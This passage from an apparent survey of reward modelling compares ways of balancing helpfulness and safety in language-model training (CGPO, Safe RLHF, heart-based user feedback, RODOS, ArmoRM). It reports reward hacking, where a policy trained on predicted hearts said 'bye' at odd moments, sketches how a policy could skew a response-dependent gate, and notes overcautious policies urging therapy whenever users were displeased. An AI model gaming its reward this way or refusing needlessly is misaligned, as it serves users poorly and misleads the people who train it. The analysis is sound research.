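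One of Xu and colleagues' examples of reward hacking is a borderline case. A user asks which little-known things could kill a person instantly. The reward model gave 0.37 to a response that simply lists them and −0.44 to one that opens with a long caution, but Xu and colleagues label the first low quality and the second high quality. Many people would prefer the plain list, since knowing about such dangers helps people avoid them. Xu and colleagues classify the prompt under safety and treat the reward model's preference as an error, but the disagreement could just as well be a value conflict.

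The policy's input doesn't include a prompt's task label, so the policy will tend to treat similar prompts alike even if they are sorted into different tasks. Suppose 70% of medicine questions go to general chat and 30% to harmful intent, with equal batch sizes and equal task weights. Leaving the judges aside, the combined training signal gives helpfulness a weight of about 0.7, and A beats B. If the developer doubles the weight of the harmful intent task, the weight on helpfulness falls to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54, and B beats A. For prompts near the boundary, CGPO brings back the linear mix that Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid, with a weight that nobody chose directly.

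The developer can also shift the balance through the judges. Adding the safety judge to general chat would catch D, and the developer can read and edit the list of unsafe categories in that judge's instructions. But with more judges on one task, every response to a prompt may fail at least one of them. CODPO skips such prompts, so the policy learns nothing from the prompts on which the judges conflict.

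The task weights are the easiest part of the tradeoff to change, but Xu and colleagues did not publish the values they used. They suggest automating the weights in future work, which would save tuning but give people even fewer places to set priorities explicitly.

### How a constraint differs from a weight

The "constrained" in CGPO's name refers to its judges. A constraint sets a minimum standard for one criterion, and training then improves the other as much as possible. Weighting the two criteria would instead fix the rate at which one can be traded for the other, leaving the final level of each to depend on training.

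*Safe RLHF*, from Peking University, trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. People also labeled each response as safe or unsafe, and training pushed the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. The policy then had to maximize average helpfulness while keeping average cost under a limit, which was 0 in the first of three rounds and −3 in the other two.

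The algorithm enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a penalty rate that changes during training. At each step the policy trains to increase R − λC, and then λ changes:

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

In the later rounds, α was 0.04. If λ is 1, an average cost 2 above the limit raises it to 1.08, and an average cost 2 below the limit lowers it to 0.92. The penalty therefore grows while the policy is too harmful and shrinks once it is safe enough.

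At any given moment, λ is just a tradeoff weight, equivalent to a helpfulness weight of 1 / (1 + λ), so λ = 1 means equal weights. If cost is the negative of the safety score, A beats B on the medicine question when λ is below about 0.67. The developers influence λ only indirectly, by choosing the limit and the training prompts. Adding more dangerous prompts would probably raise the average cost and therefore λ, making the policy more cautious on every prompt, including the medicine question.

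The developers compared their method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier when GPT-4 judged the responses. This is decent evidence that adjusting the weight helps, though a finer search might have found a better fixed value. Over the three rounds, harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the developers' test prompts. The whole drop can't be attributed to the constraint, because each round also added new human comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke failures.

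Limiting the average cost lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones, a weakness that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues count negative costs as zero, so the average becomes 2.5 and the penalty still applies. They tested both versions on a model that met the average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the ordinary constraint did not improve safety further, while their version reduced the number of unsafe responses.

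CGPO avoids this problem by judging each response separately, so a very safe answer to one prompt can't make up for a dangerous answer to another. It also has no multiplier to tune. Xu and colleagues prove that CRPG's violations shrink toward zero as training continues if the best policy can pass every judge and some other assumptions hold. But the proof covers only violations that the judges detect, and CRPG still had a 5% violation rate on Meta's safety test.

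Later work on multipliers still leaves the same choice to people. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a limit that the user specifies and also caps the multiplier. If the policy can't meet the limit even at the cap, the constraint turns into an ordinary fixed weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines chosen weights for flexible goals with multipliers for strict ones, so a developer has to say openly which values are negotiable.

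### Training on users' reactions

Meta later used a variant of CGPO to add a third objective alongside helpfulness and safety. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart emoji, which only about 0.1% of messages get. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active again in their second week.

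Each of the three reward models scored its own set of prompts, so the weights below work like CGPO's task weights. Meta started the policy from Llama 3 70B and trained it with CRRAFT on the best of four responses. Meta then randomly assigned real users to one of three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
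| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version raised the rate of hearts from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though they randomized users, who can each send many prompts.

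Han and colleagues describe the aggressive version's loss of helpfulness as 16%, but a percentage means little for a score with an arbitrary zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means people would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time, so the loss is noticeable but modest.

The safety weight stayed at 0.3, but its share of the total weight fell from 30% in the baseline to 23% in the aggressive version. A developer can therefore make safety count for less by adding another objective, without changing the safety weight.

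The new objective also conflicted directly with safety, because the heart model sometimes penalized justified refusals, which users rarely like. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only marginally, so Han and colleagues left most of them in and relied on the safety model to compensate. But the safety model scored only the adversarial prompts. There was no safety score to offset the heart model on the ordinary user prompts where it set the reward, so any protection there had to carry over from the safety task.

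The trained models also learned to exploit the heart model. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version started saying goodbye at odd moments, sometimes after every message from a user typing gibberish. Han and colleagues found no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but its use of "bye" rose more than half as much as the aggressive version's. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

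Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights on predicted hearts, and judged the moderate version a healthy balance. For future work, they suggest a constraint instead, giving a response credit for predicted hearts only if its helpfulness score is high. The helpfulness model would probably give a goodbye a high score at the end of a conversation and a low one in the middle, so the constraint could separate the two cases, which a smaller weight on hearts can't do.

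## A classifier that picks the reward model: RODOS and ARLISS

CGPO needs someone to sort the training prompts into tasks or write task definitions that a language model can apply. A developer can instead train a small classifier to recognize a prompt's domain and pick the matching reward model. Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024) tried the simplest version of this in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, because a single reward model may fit some domains badly and usually has to be retrained from scratch to add a new domain.

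### Five datasets and three designs

Namgoong and colleagues took five public datasets and treated each one as a domain:

| Dataset | Contents | Training pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conversations compared for helpfulness or harmlessness | 80,307 | 57% |
| SHP | Questions and posts with two human-written replies | 19,493 | 14% |
| HellaSwag | Passages with a right and a wrong ending | 19,952 | 14% |
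| Dahoas | Prompts with two model-written responses | 14,913 | 11% |
| Oasst | Prompts with ranked human-written responses | 6,176 | 4% |

They built their reward models from DeBERTa-v3, a family of small language models that read text but don't generate it, and compared three designs.

- **MoRE** (Mixture of Reward Experts) is a single reward model with several experts near its output. A gate picks two experts for each input and takes a weighted sum of their outputs, which a final layer turns into a score. The model trains on all five datasets together, so nothing ties an expert to a particular dataset.
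- **RODOS** (Router for Domain-Specific Reward Models) has five separate reward models, one for each dataset. A sixth model, the router, reads the prompt and picks one of them.
- **ARLISS** (Adapter Router Lightweight Integrated Rewards Switching) works like RODOS, but the router and the five reward models are adapters on one shared model.

The adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + AB. With the rank of 12 that Namgoong and colleagues chose, adapting a 768 × 768 matrix means training 18,432 numbers instead of 589,824. To score a response, ARLISS runs the router adapter on the prompt, then swaps in the reward adapter that the router picked. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) avoids this switching by permanently adding a reward adapter to the weights, but that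 only works with one reward model.

### Accuracy and cost

The table compares the three designs, which all use the 184-million-parameter base version of DeBERTa, with single reward models trained on all five datasets. Accuracies are percentages averaged over five random seeds, and random guessing would score 50.

| | Single, large | Single, base | MoRE | RODOS | ARLISS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
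| Anthropic | 63.6 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| SHP | 63.5 | 62.3 | 62.7 | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| HellaSwag | 49.9 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Dahoas | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Oasst | 71.7 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| Average | 69.72 | 69.48 | 69.61 | 70.03 | 69.75 |
| Parameters (millions) | 435 | 185 | 207 | 1,110 | 197 |
| Training time per epoch (seconds) | 17,392 | – | 5,010 | 7,355 | 7,067 |

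RODOS has the highest average, but it leads the large single model by only 0.31 points, and Namgoong and colleagues treat scores less than two points apart as statistically similar. The large model's average also had a standard deviation of 0.48 points across seeds. So the experiment doesn't show that routing is more accurate than one large reward model.

The two-point standard is very loose, though. By that standard, a BERT model with 29 million parameters and no router, which averaged 68.07%, is also similar to the large model. The large model was also trained with a smaller batch size because of memory limits, which makes the comparison less reliable. RODOS beats a single model of the same base size by 0.55 points, which is probably more than chance variation between seeds. Nearly all of that gain comes from the Anthropic and SHP datasets, and RODOS uses six times as many parameters as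 the single model.

Two of the five datasets are almost useless for evaluating routing. Every design gets nearly all of Dahoas right and does no better than chance on HellaSwag. Even the reward model that RODOS trained only on HellaSwag did no better than chance there, so routing examples to it doesn't help.

ARLISS is 55% smaller than the large single model, but most of the saving comes from using a smaller language model. The single base model is slightly smaller than ARLISS, and its average is only 0.27 points lower. ARLISS is much smaller than RODOS because its six adapters add only about 13 million parameters to the shared model, but it takes 0.19 seconds to score an input, compared with 0.08 for RODOS.

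The best argument for routing here is that adding a domain takes less training time. For a developer adding Oasst to the other four reward models, one epoch of training would take 235 seconds for the new reward model and 2,426 seconds for the router. That is about 15% of the time needed for an epoch of the large single model. The other four reward models would stay unchanged, so adding Oasst could affect the old domains only if the router started sending their prompts to the wrong reward model.

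*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) provides better evidence that mixing domains can hurt. Quan trained reward models on Chinese-language data for roleplay, chitchat and text creation. Separate models scored 56.7%, 54.3% and 58.1% on their own domains, while a single model trained on all three scored 52.0%, 51.5% and 54.8%. Separate training improved scores by three to five points, although none of the models did much better than guessing.

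Namgoong and colleagues only tested whether the reward models rank pairs correctly, and didn't train a policy with them. Ranking a pair avoids the mismatched scales that affected Llama 2's rule because the same reward model scores both responses, but the problem can return in reinforcement learning. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a system that sends each training example to its own task's reward function. The system keeps all the rewards on a common scale so that no task dominates.

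### What the router learns

The router learns which dataset a prompt resembles. Namgoong and colleagues don't report how often it picks the right dataset, but the task is probably easy, because the datasets differ in format as well as subject. In *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a similar classifier on at most 1,000 examples from each of five other datasets, and it identified a prompt's dataset 99.7% of the time.

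Even perfect accuracy on this task wouldn't show that the router picks the best reward model. A dataset groups examples by how they were collected, and it may cover many subjects. SHP, for example, includes academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions. RODOS would send a question about a legal dispute with noisy neighbors to the same reward model as a question about Thor in Marvel comics.

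A dataset labeled "chat" can be even more varied. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) sorted the prompts in one chat dataset into twelve subjects. The largest was technology and computing, at 24%, and only 4.4% of the prompts were about mathematics and statistics. Yet a policy trained on this dataset with a reward model scored 79.2% on a mathematics benchmark, almost matching the 79.8% scored by a policy trained on mathematics problems.

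*Brainstacks* (2026) describes a router trained on measured results instead of domain labels, though its adapters perform tasks rather than score responses. The best combination of adapters often left out the one for the prompt's nominal domain. A developer could similarly measure which reward model agrees with people most often on each kind of prompt. The router in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) learns this kind of reliability from preference data and keeps learning while the policy trains. Learning reliability should help when reward models differ in accuracy, but not when they reflect conflicting values.

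### Conflicts inside one domain

Routing between datasets doesn't resolve a conflict within a dataset. The Anthropic data, which makes up more than half of the training pairs, is the clearest case. Bai and colleagues collected its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, but RODOS treats them as one domain with one reward model. If the router sends the medicine question to that model, it still hasn't chosen between helpfulness and harmlessness. Namgoong and colleagues report a single accuracy for the whole dataset, 63.3%. If the two kinds of comparison were equally common, that figure could mean about 63% on each, or 76% on one and about 50% on the other.

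Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both kinds of comparison may first classify the prompt and then score the response accordingly. If so, the Anthropic reward model contains a second router that nobody designed and whose routing decisions aren't logged.

A developer could make this choice explicit by splitting the Anthropic data into two domains. But the new router would still learn where prompts came from, and the harmlessness prompts came from workers trying to provoke bad behavior. A worried parent asking about exceeding the dose of a medicine sounds like someone who wants help, so the router would probably pick the helpfulness model, which ranks even the dangerous answer D above the cautious B. The router would have learned to detect hostile intent, which is a poor predictor of the harm an honest question could lead to.

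Separate reward models also wouldn't settle how much each criterion should count. Bai and colleagues found that some of their early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. That share acts as a tradeoff weight, and it would matter just as much with a perfect router.

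Quan's system does separate criteria within a domain. A small classifier first sorts each prompt into one of five task categories. Within roleplay, six adapters then score qualities such as empathy, conversational sense and richness of content, and a small network combines what they learned into one score. This raised accuracy on roleplay from 56% to 68%, a bigger gain than Quan got from separating the domains. A developer can see how a response does on each quality, but the final network learned from people's overall preferences how to combine them. No one specified how much empathy should count relative to content, and the network has no single number for this that a developer could read or change.

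MoRE learns even the division into domains during training. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) examined what the experts in such models learn. In conventional versions, the gate spread its weight almost evenly and the experts behaved much alike. MoRE's gate may behave differently because it uses only two experts at a time. When Wang and colleagues added penalties that favored concentrated weights and distinct experts, the gate recovered all four subject areas of SHP without seeing their labels, but accuracy fell by two to three points.

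On a larger dataset, one of the resulting experts mostly received requests for help with illegal, harmful or sexually explicit activities. Of six experts that Wang and colleagues give as examples, this one's description best matched the prompts it received. But it was only 3.4 points more accurate on those prompts than the average expert, while the other five led by 19 to 32 points. Learning to recognize dangerous prompts was evidently much easier than learning to judge the responses to them.

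In *Beyond Routing Weights*, the same group (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) points out that routing weights show which prompts an expert receives but not how it judges responses. They propose measuring an expert's contribution to the choice by multiplying its weight by the gap between its scores for the two responses. On examples selected this way, the expert and the whole model preferred the same response 93% of the time, compared with 78% on examples selected by routing weight alone. RODOS has the same limitation as routing weights, because a log entry that reads "Anthropic" shows which reward model scored a response but not how that model traded helpfulness against harm.

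### Prompts that belong to two domains

Suppose the developer has split the Anthropic data, and the router gives the medicine question a 55% chance of being a helpfulness prompt and a 45% chance of being a harmlessness prompt. RODOS uses only the helpfulness model, so A beats B by 0.9 to 0.5. If a small change in wording lowered the helpfulness probability to 49%, RODOS would use only the harmlessness model, and B would beat A by 0.9 to 0.3. In each case the other criterion has no influence, although the router's two probabilities were almost equal.

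Using the two probabilities as weights would make the result less abrupt. At 55% and 45%, B wins 0.68 to 0.63. But 55% is an estimate of where the prompt came from, and there's no reason it should also be the right weight for helpfulness. The weights of a gate, such as the one in ArmoRM, need a separate justification.

Molavi and colleagues ran the closest test of prompts that span two domains, though their adapters answer questions instead of scoring responses. Each test prompt contained a mathematics problem and an unrelated yes-or-no question about a passage. One method picked a single adapter for the whole prompt, while the other could switch adapters at each token. Neither method was trained on mixed prompts.

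| Accuracy (%) | Mathematics | Yes-or-no question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter per prompt | 61.6 | 63.9 | 62.8 |
| One adapter per token | 59.0 | 73.0 | 66.0 |

On ordinary prompts from a single domain, picking one adapter for the whole prompt did slightly better, averaging 72.8% against 72.1%. So a classifier like the one in RODOS works well when each prompt clearly belongs to one domain, but is less accurate otherwise.

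Switching adapters partway through helps because the mixed prompts consist of two separate questions, each with a right answer. The medicine question doesn't split this way, because the sentence stating the dangerous dose is useful to a worried parent and could also help someone planning an overdose. Both criteria therefore apply to the same words.

Other recent systems let a router pick several adapters at once. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) describes one that can, for example, choose adapters for a warm tone and a concise explanation for the same request, and then add them. These adapters change the policy's own behavior, and the router learns from preference profiles that state which adapters fit. Warmth and concision are also fairly easy to combine. Adding adapters for full answers and for caution would produce some compromise, but the developer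 would have to test the result to find out what that compromise was.

Adapter routing has also grown in scale. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) tests a router on a pool of more than 1,500 adapters, but these also perform tasks rather than score responses. Developers have mostly combined reward adapters in ensembles instead of routing between them. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) puts several reward adapters on one shared model to avoid needing separate reward models, and *RewardUQ* (2026) uses such an ensemble to estimate how uncertain a score is.

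The same approach could make ARLISS's choices easier to examine. Its reward adapters share one model, so a developer could run both the helpfulness and harmlessness adapters on a sample of prompts and flag the prompts where they rank the responses differently. Some of these disagreements would come from accuracy gaps, and the rest would be value conflicts that the router currently settles by resemblance. People could then decide how to handle those conflicts.

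## A learned gate that weights nineteen criteria: ArmoRM

RODOS scores each response with a single reward model, so the other criteria don't affect the score. A gate can instead keep all the criteria and vary their weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a reward model that does this, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It gives every response 19 scores, and a small network sets their weights based on the prompt. The reasoning is similar to Meta's case for CGPO. Safety should count heavily on prompts that easily draw unsafe responses, and much less on requests for help with mathematics.

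### From ratings to nineteen scores

Comparisons discard information. If raters gave two responses 1 and 5, the resulting pair looks the same as one with ratings of 2 and 3. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore trained on the ratings themselves. They took a Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters, which four of the five had earlier helped to train on comparisons, froze it, and added a linear layer that turns its internal features into 19 numbers. Training minimizes the squared error:

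loss = ‖ Wᵀf(x, y) − r ‖²

Here f(x, y) stands for the features of prompt x and response y, W for the new layer's weights, and r for the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. No example has all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones. The criteria come from eight datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
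| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Overall score |
| Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| OpenOrca | 13,000 | A language model's rating |
| Math-Preference | 2,400 | Instruction following (shared with UltraFeedback) |

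Helpfulness appears twice because 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, using different rubrics. Five criteria concern code and only one concerns safety. That balance probably depends more on which rated datasets existed in 2024 than on anyone's view of which values matter.

### Taking out the preference for length

Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, and a gate whose weights can't be negative would pass that bias on. Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract it first:

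adjusted score = score − λ · verbosity score

Each criterion has its own λ, chosen so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.5 for helpfulness. A long response that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.7 for verbosity drops to 0.45, while a shorter one that scores 0.7 and 0.4 drops to 0.50 and ranks higher.

This correction is a written rule inside a learned system, and the gate can't change λ to suit the prompt. It makes length neutral on average, but some prompts call for a long answer and others for a single word. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, found almost no effect of length on ArmoRM's scores. That fits the correction's purpose, although the test used only three pairs of responses.

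### The gate and its training

The gate takes the features at the end of the prompt, f(x), and passes them through three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. A softmax then converts the 19 outputs z into positive weights that sum to one:

gᵢ(x) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₁₉))

The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores r′:

R(x, y) = g₁(x) · r′₁ + … + g₁₉(x) · r′₁₉

No one labels the correct weights for a prompt. The gate learns them from about a million comparisons pooled from ten datasets, using the Bradley-Terry loss with a scale β:

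loss = −log σ( β · (R(chosen) − R(rejected)) )

Only the gate and the scale β change at this stage. The scale matters because the gaps between scores are small. Nadaf measured typical gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 on RewardBench pairs, using the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 criteria. Without a scale, a gap of 0.10 would predict a preference of only 52%. With β at its starting value of 100, even a gap of 0.02 predicts 88%.

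Since the large model stays frozen, the developers could compute its features once and store them. They fitted the 19 scores on a CPU and trained the gate on one GPU in under ten minutes. A developer who disliked the gate's tradeoffs could retrain it on other comparisons with very little compute.

### Accuracy in 2024 and since

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the first RewardBench in 2024, close to the 89.3 of an NVIDIA reward model with 340 billion parameters. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's frozen features scored 83.6. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also replaced the gate with 19 learned weights that stay the same for every prompt, which separates the gate's contribution from that of the ratings:

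| | Ordinary chat | Trick questions | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets (half weight) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 |
| ArmoRM, fixed weights | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 | 84.9 |
| ArmoRM, gate | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |

The gate adds 4.1 points, and the trick questions account for 3.2 of them. This is good evidence that prompt-dependent weights help with accuracy gaps. Safety, which motivated the gate, improved by only two points because the fixed weights already did well there. RewardBench doesn't test how the gate handles a value conflict.

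Other reward models soon overtook ArmoRM. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives averages over the four main categories of 90.8 for ArmoRM and 93.1 for Skywork-Reward, a later 8-billion-parameter model that outputs a single score and has no gate. NVIDIA reported 94.1 for a 70-billion-parameter model that combines regression on ratings with Bradley-Terry training. By September 2025 ArmoRM ranked 24th on the RewardBench leaderboard, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). It is also not among the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list for RewardBench 2, the lowest of which scored 72.5.

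Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, blame a shortage of ratings on multiple criteria, which are expensive to collect from people and often poor when a language model supplies them. Comparisons are plentiful. Their reward model has one output trained on comparisons and several trained on ratings, all sharing the same features. It has no gate, and when it combines the outputs, it averages them.

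They also trained policies against the reward model, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not do with ArmoRM. On prompts unlike its training data, it was less prone to reward hacking than the alternatives they tried. The single comparison-trained score worked about as well as the average of all the scores, so the ratings seem to have helped mainly by improving the shared features.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain this with a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, a high single score guarantees a minimum average across the criteria. But five criteria can average 0.6 even when one of them is zero. The theorem also assumes that the single score and the ratings tend to rise together, which is doubtful when the criteria conflict.

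### What the gate learns from a value conflict

The results in this part are derivations from ArmoRM's loss applied to the medicine question, and no one has reported them as experimental findings. Assume just two criteria, ignore the length correction, and let w be the weight on helpfulness. Response A then leads response B by w − 0.6. Suppose β has settled at 10 and a share q of labelers prefers A. The average loss is

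−q · log σ(10(w − 0.6)) − (1 − q) · log σ(−10(w − 0.6))

Its slope with respect to w is 10 · (σ(10(w − 0.6)) − q). The loss is lowest where this slope is zero, which happens when the predicted chance of preferring A equals the actual share q. Solving for w gives

w = 0.6 + ln(q / (1 − q)) / 10

If 70% of labelers prefer A, the best-fitting weight is 0.685 and A scores higher. If 30% prefer A, the weight is 0.515 and B scores higher. In both cases, the weight makes the scores reproduce the labelers' split, so the majority's preferred response gets the higher score.

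The second helpfulness weight, 0.515, is slightly higher than the safety weight, but the cautious response still wins because its lead on safety is larger than A's lead on helpfulness. The weight also compensates for errors in the scores. If A's safety score were wrongly 0.6 instead of 0.3, the same 70% majority would produce a helpfulness weight of 0.55. Two groups of labelers with the same priorities can therefore produce different weights.

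Now suppose the comparisons come from two datasets. Labelers for the first prefer A in 90% of cases, perhaps because they were told to reward complete answers, while labelers for the second prefer A in 10%. If the gate can't tell from the prompt which dataset it came from, only the pooled share matters:

| Rows from first dataset : rows from second | Share preferring A | Helpfulness weight | Winner |
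|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 70% | 0.685 | A |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 0.600 | Tie |
| 1 : 3 | 30% | 0.515 | B |

When the training datasets disagree, the verdict depends on which one supplied more comparisons. Theorists have linked this kind of pooling to a voting rule called the Borda count. In ArmoRM's training data, UltraFeedback supplied 340,000 comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings, and HelpSteer supplied 37,000 based on people's ratings. The paper lists no sampling weights to offset the difference. If the two datasets disagreed about a kind of prompt that is equally common in both, the comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings would outnumber those based on people's by about nine to one.

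Molavi and colleagues trained a classifier that told the datasets apart almost perfectly, and the gate may well be able to do the same. It would then learn a weight of 0.82 for prompts that resemble the first dataset and 0.38 for prompts that resemble the second. A worried parent would get the full answer or the cautious one depending on which dataset the question resembled. More training wouldn't fix this, because each weight correctly fits its dataset's labels.

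The majority is usually right when labelers disagree because some made mistakes, and even in a value conflict a developer might reasonably defer to a well-chosen group. But the proportions in ArmoRM's pool come from the sizes of public datasets, and nothing in the paper suggests that anyone chose them to represent a group whose priorities should count.

### Whether the weights make sense

Wang, Xiong and colleagues present ArmoRM as interpretable because anyone can read the weights for a given prompt. That is an advantage over a single score, but their experiments test only the accuracy of the final ranking. The weights in the paper's diagram, 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for correctness, must be illustrative, since they add up to 1.4 and softmax weights can't total more than 1.

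The model's public description page, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, lists the gate's actual weights for an example prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest weight, 0.199, goes to code complexity and is almost four times what each criterion would get if all 19 counted equally. The next largest in magnitude are −0.109 for verbosity, which is negative because of the length correction, and 0.079 for instruction following. The page does not explain why code complexity should matter for a question about vocabulary.

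One example can't show how often this happens, but the training method makes it unsurprising. The code complexity score was trained on ratings of code, so it is extrapolating when applied to a list of synonyms, and it may respond to something like the variety of the words. If that predicts which response people prefer, the gate will give the score weight. The label "code complexity" is then a poor guide to what the score measures on this prompt.

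Later users have mostly accepted the claim or bypassed the gate. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) cites ArmoRM's accuracy and interpretable scores as reasons for choosing it, but ranks candidate texts by the final score. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combines pairs of the 19 scores at equal weight, without the gate. This second use shows that developers can easily replace ArmoRM's tradeoffs with ones they state explicitly.

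Nadaf noted that ArmoRM has no single internal direction that represents reward, because the weights change with each prompt. By default, the library uses the average of the 19 criteria instead, which leaves the gate out of the analysis. Nadaf also ranked the model's internal components in two ways, by how much each one adds to the score and by how much the score changes when that component's activity is replaced. Across three pairs of responses, the two rankings were almost unrelated for ArmoRM, so a readable breakdown of a score may not identify what produced it.

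A developer could easily check the gate directly by running it on a few hundred prompts where people agree that safety matters and a few hundred where it clearly doesn't, then comparing the weight on the safety criterion. Neither the paper nor the description page includes such a test. Even if the gate passed, the result would only show how it weights the prompts tested. Unlike with Meta's threshold, no one could work out from the gate's roughly six million parameters what it would do with the next prompt.

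ArmoRM's decisions would be easier to audit if each criterion's weight were multiplied by the gap between the two responses' scores on it, as Wang, Mu and colleagues propose for learned experts. On the medicine question, with a helpfulness weight of 0.685, helpfulness contributes 0.685 × 0.4 = 0.274 in favor of A and safety contributes 0.315 × 0.6 = 0.189 in favor of B, so A leads by 0.085. Prompts with large contributions on opposite sides would go to human review.

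### Letting the gate see the response

ArmoRM's weights depend only on the prompt. The policy can raise its reward by improving the scores, but its response can't change how much each score counts. However, the prompt includes earlier turns of the conversation, so if the policy wrote those turns during training, it could influence the weights for its later responses.

Suppose instead that the gate's weights also depended on the response. At equal weights, A earns 0.60 on the medicine question. If A opened with a line addressed to nursing students and that line moved the helpfulness weight to 0.9, A would earn 0.84 with the same two scores. A policy with complete control over the gate would put all the weight on each response's highest-scoring criterion. A and B would then earn 0.9 each, the balanced response C would earn 0.8, and the dangerous response D would earn 0.7. Reinforcement learning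 would favor the extreme responses, A and B, over C and reward D nearly as much as C.

But sometimes only the response shows that safety matters. If a question looks harmless and the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.95, D gets a reward of 0.67 and beats the cautious B, which gets 0.52. Llama 2's threshold handles this case because it applies to the response's safety score. The policy has little to gain from triggering the threshold, since the reward then becomes that low score. A gate that also uses the response is much harder to exploit if it can only shift weight toward a criterion on which the response does badly.

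In robotics, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, use a gate that reads everything it scores. People compare two recordings of a robot's movements, and the gate weights four experts separately for each recording. An extra loss term discourages the gate from neglecting any expert:

balance loss = Σₖ (average weight of expert k − 1/4)²

Yuan and colleagues designed PrefMoE to accommodate people who judge by different standards, and policies trained with it had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks. But the gate isn't given the labeler's identity. If two people disagree about the same pair of recordings, the gate has to use the same weights for both, so the model can only fit the overall split in the labels.

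The experiment also provides little evidence about exploitation. Yuan and colleagues applied the reward model to a fixed collection of recorded movements and trained the policy on those, so the policy could not try new movements that might skew the gate's weights. A language model in reinforcement learning produces new responses at every step and would have many chances to skew them.

### Gates over experts that no one defined

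ArmoRM's criteria have names because people or language models rated each one. Later mixture-of-experts reward models often learn the experts and the gate together from comparisons alone. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues train such a model with a different loss. ArmoRM averages the scores and then predicts a preference, while their model predicts a preference from each expert and then averages the predictions:

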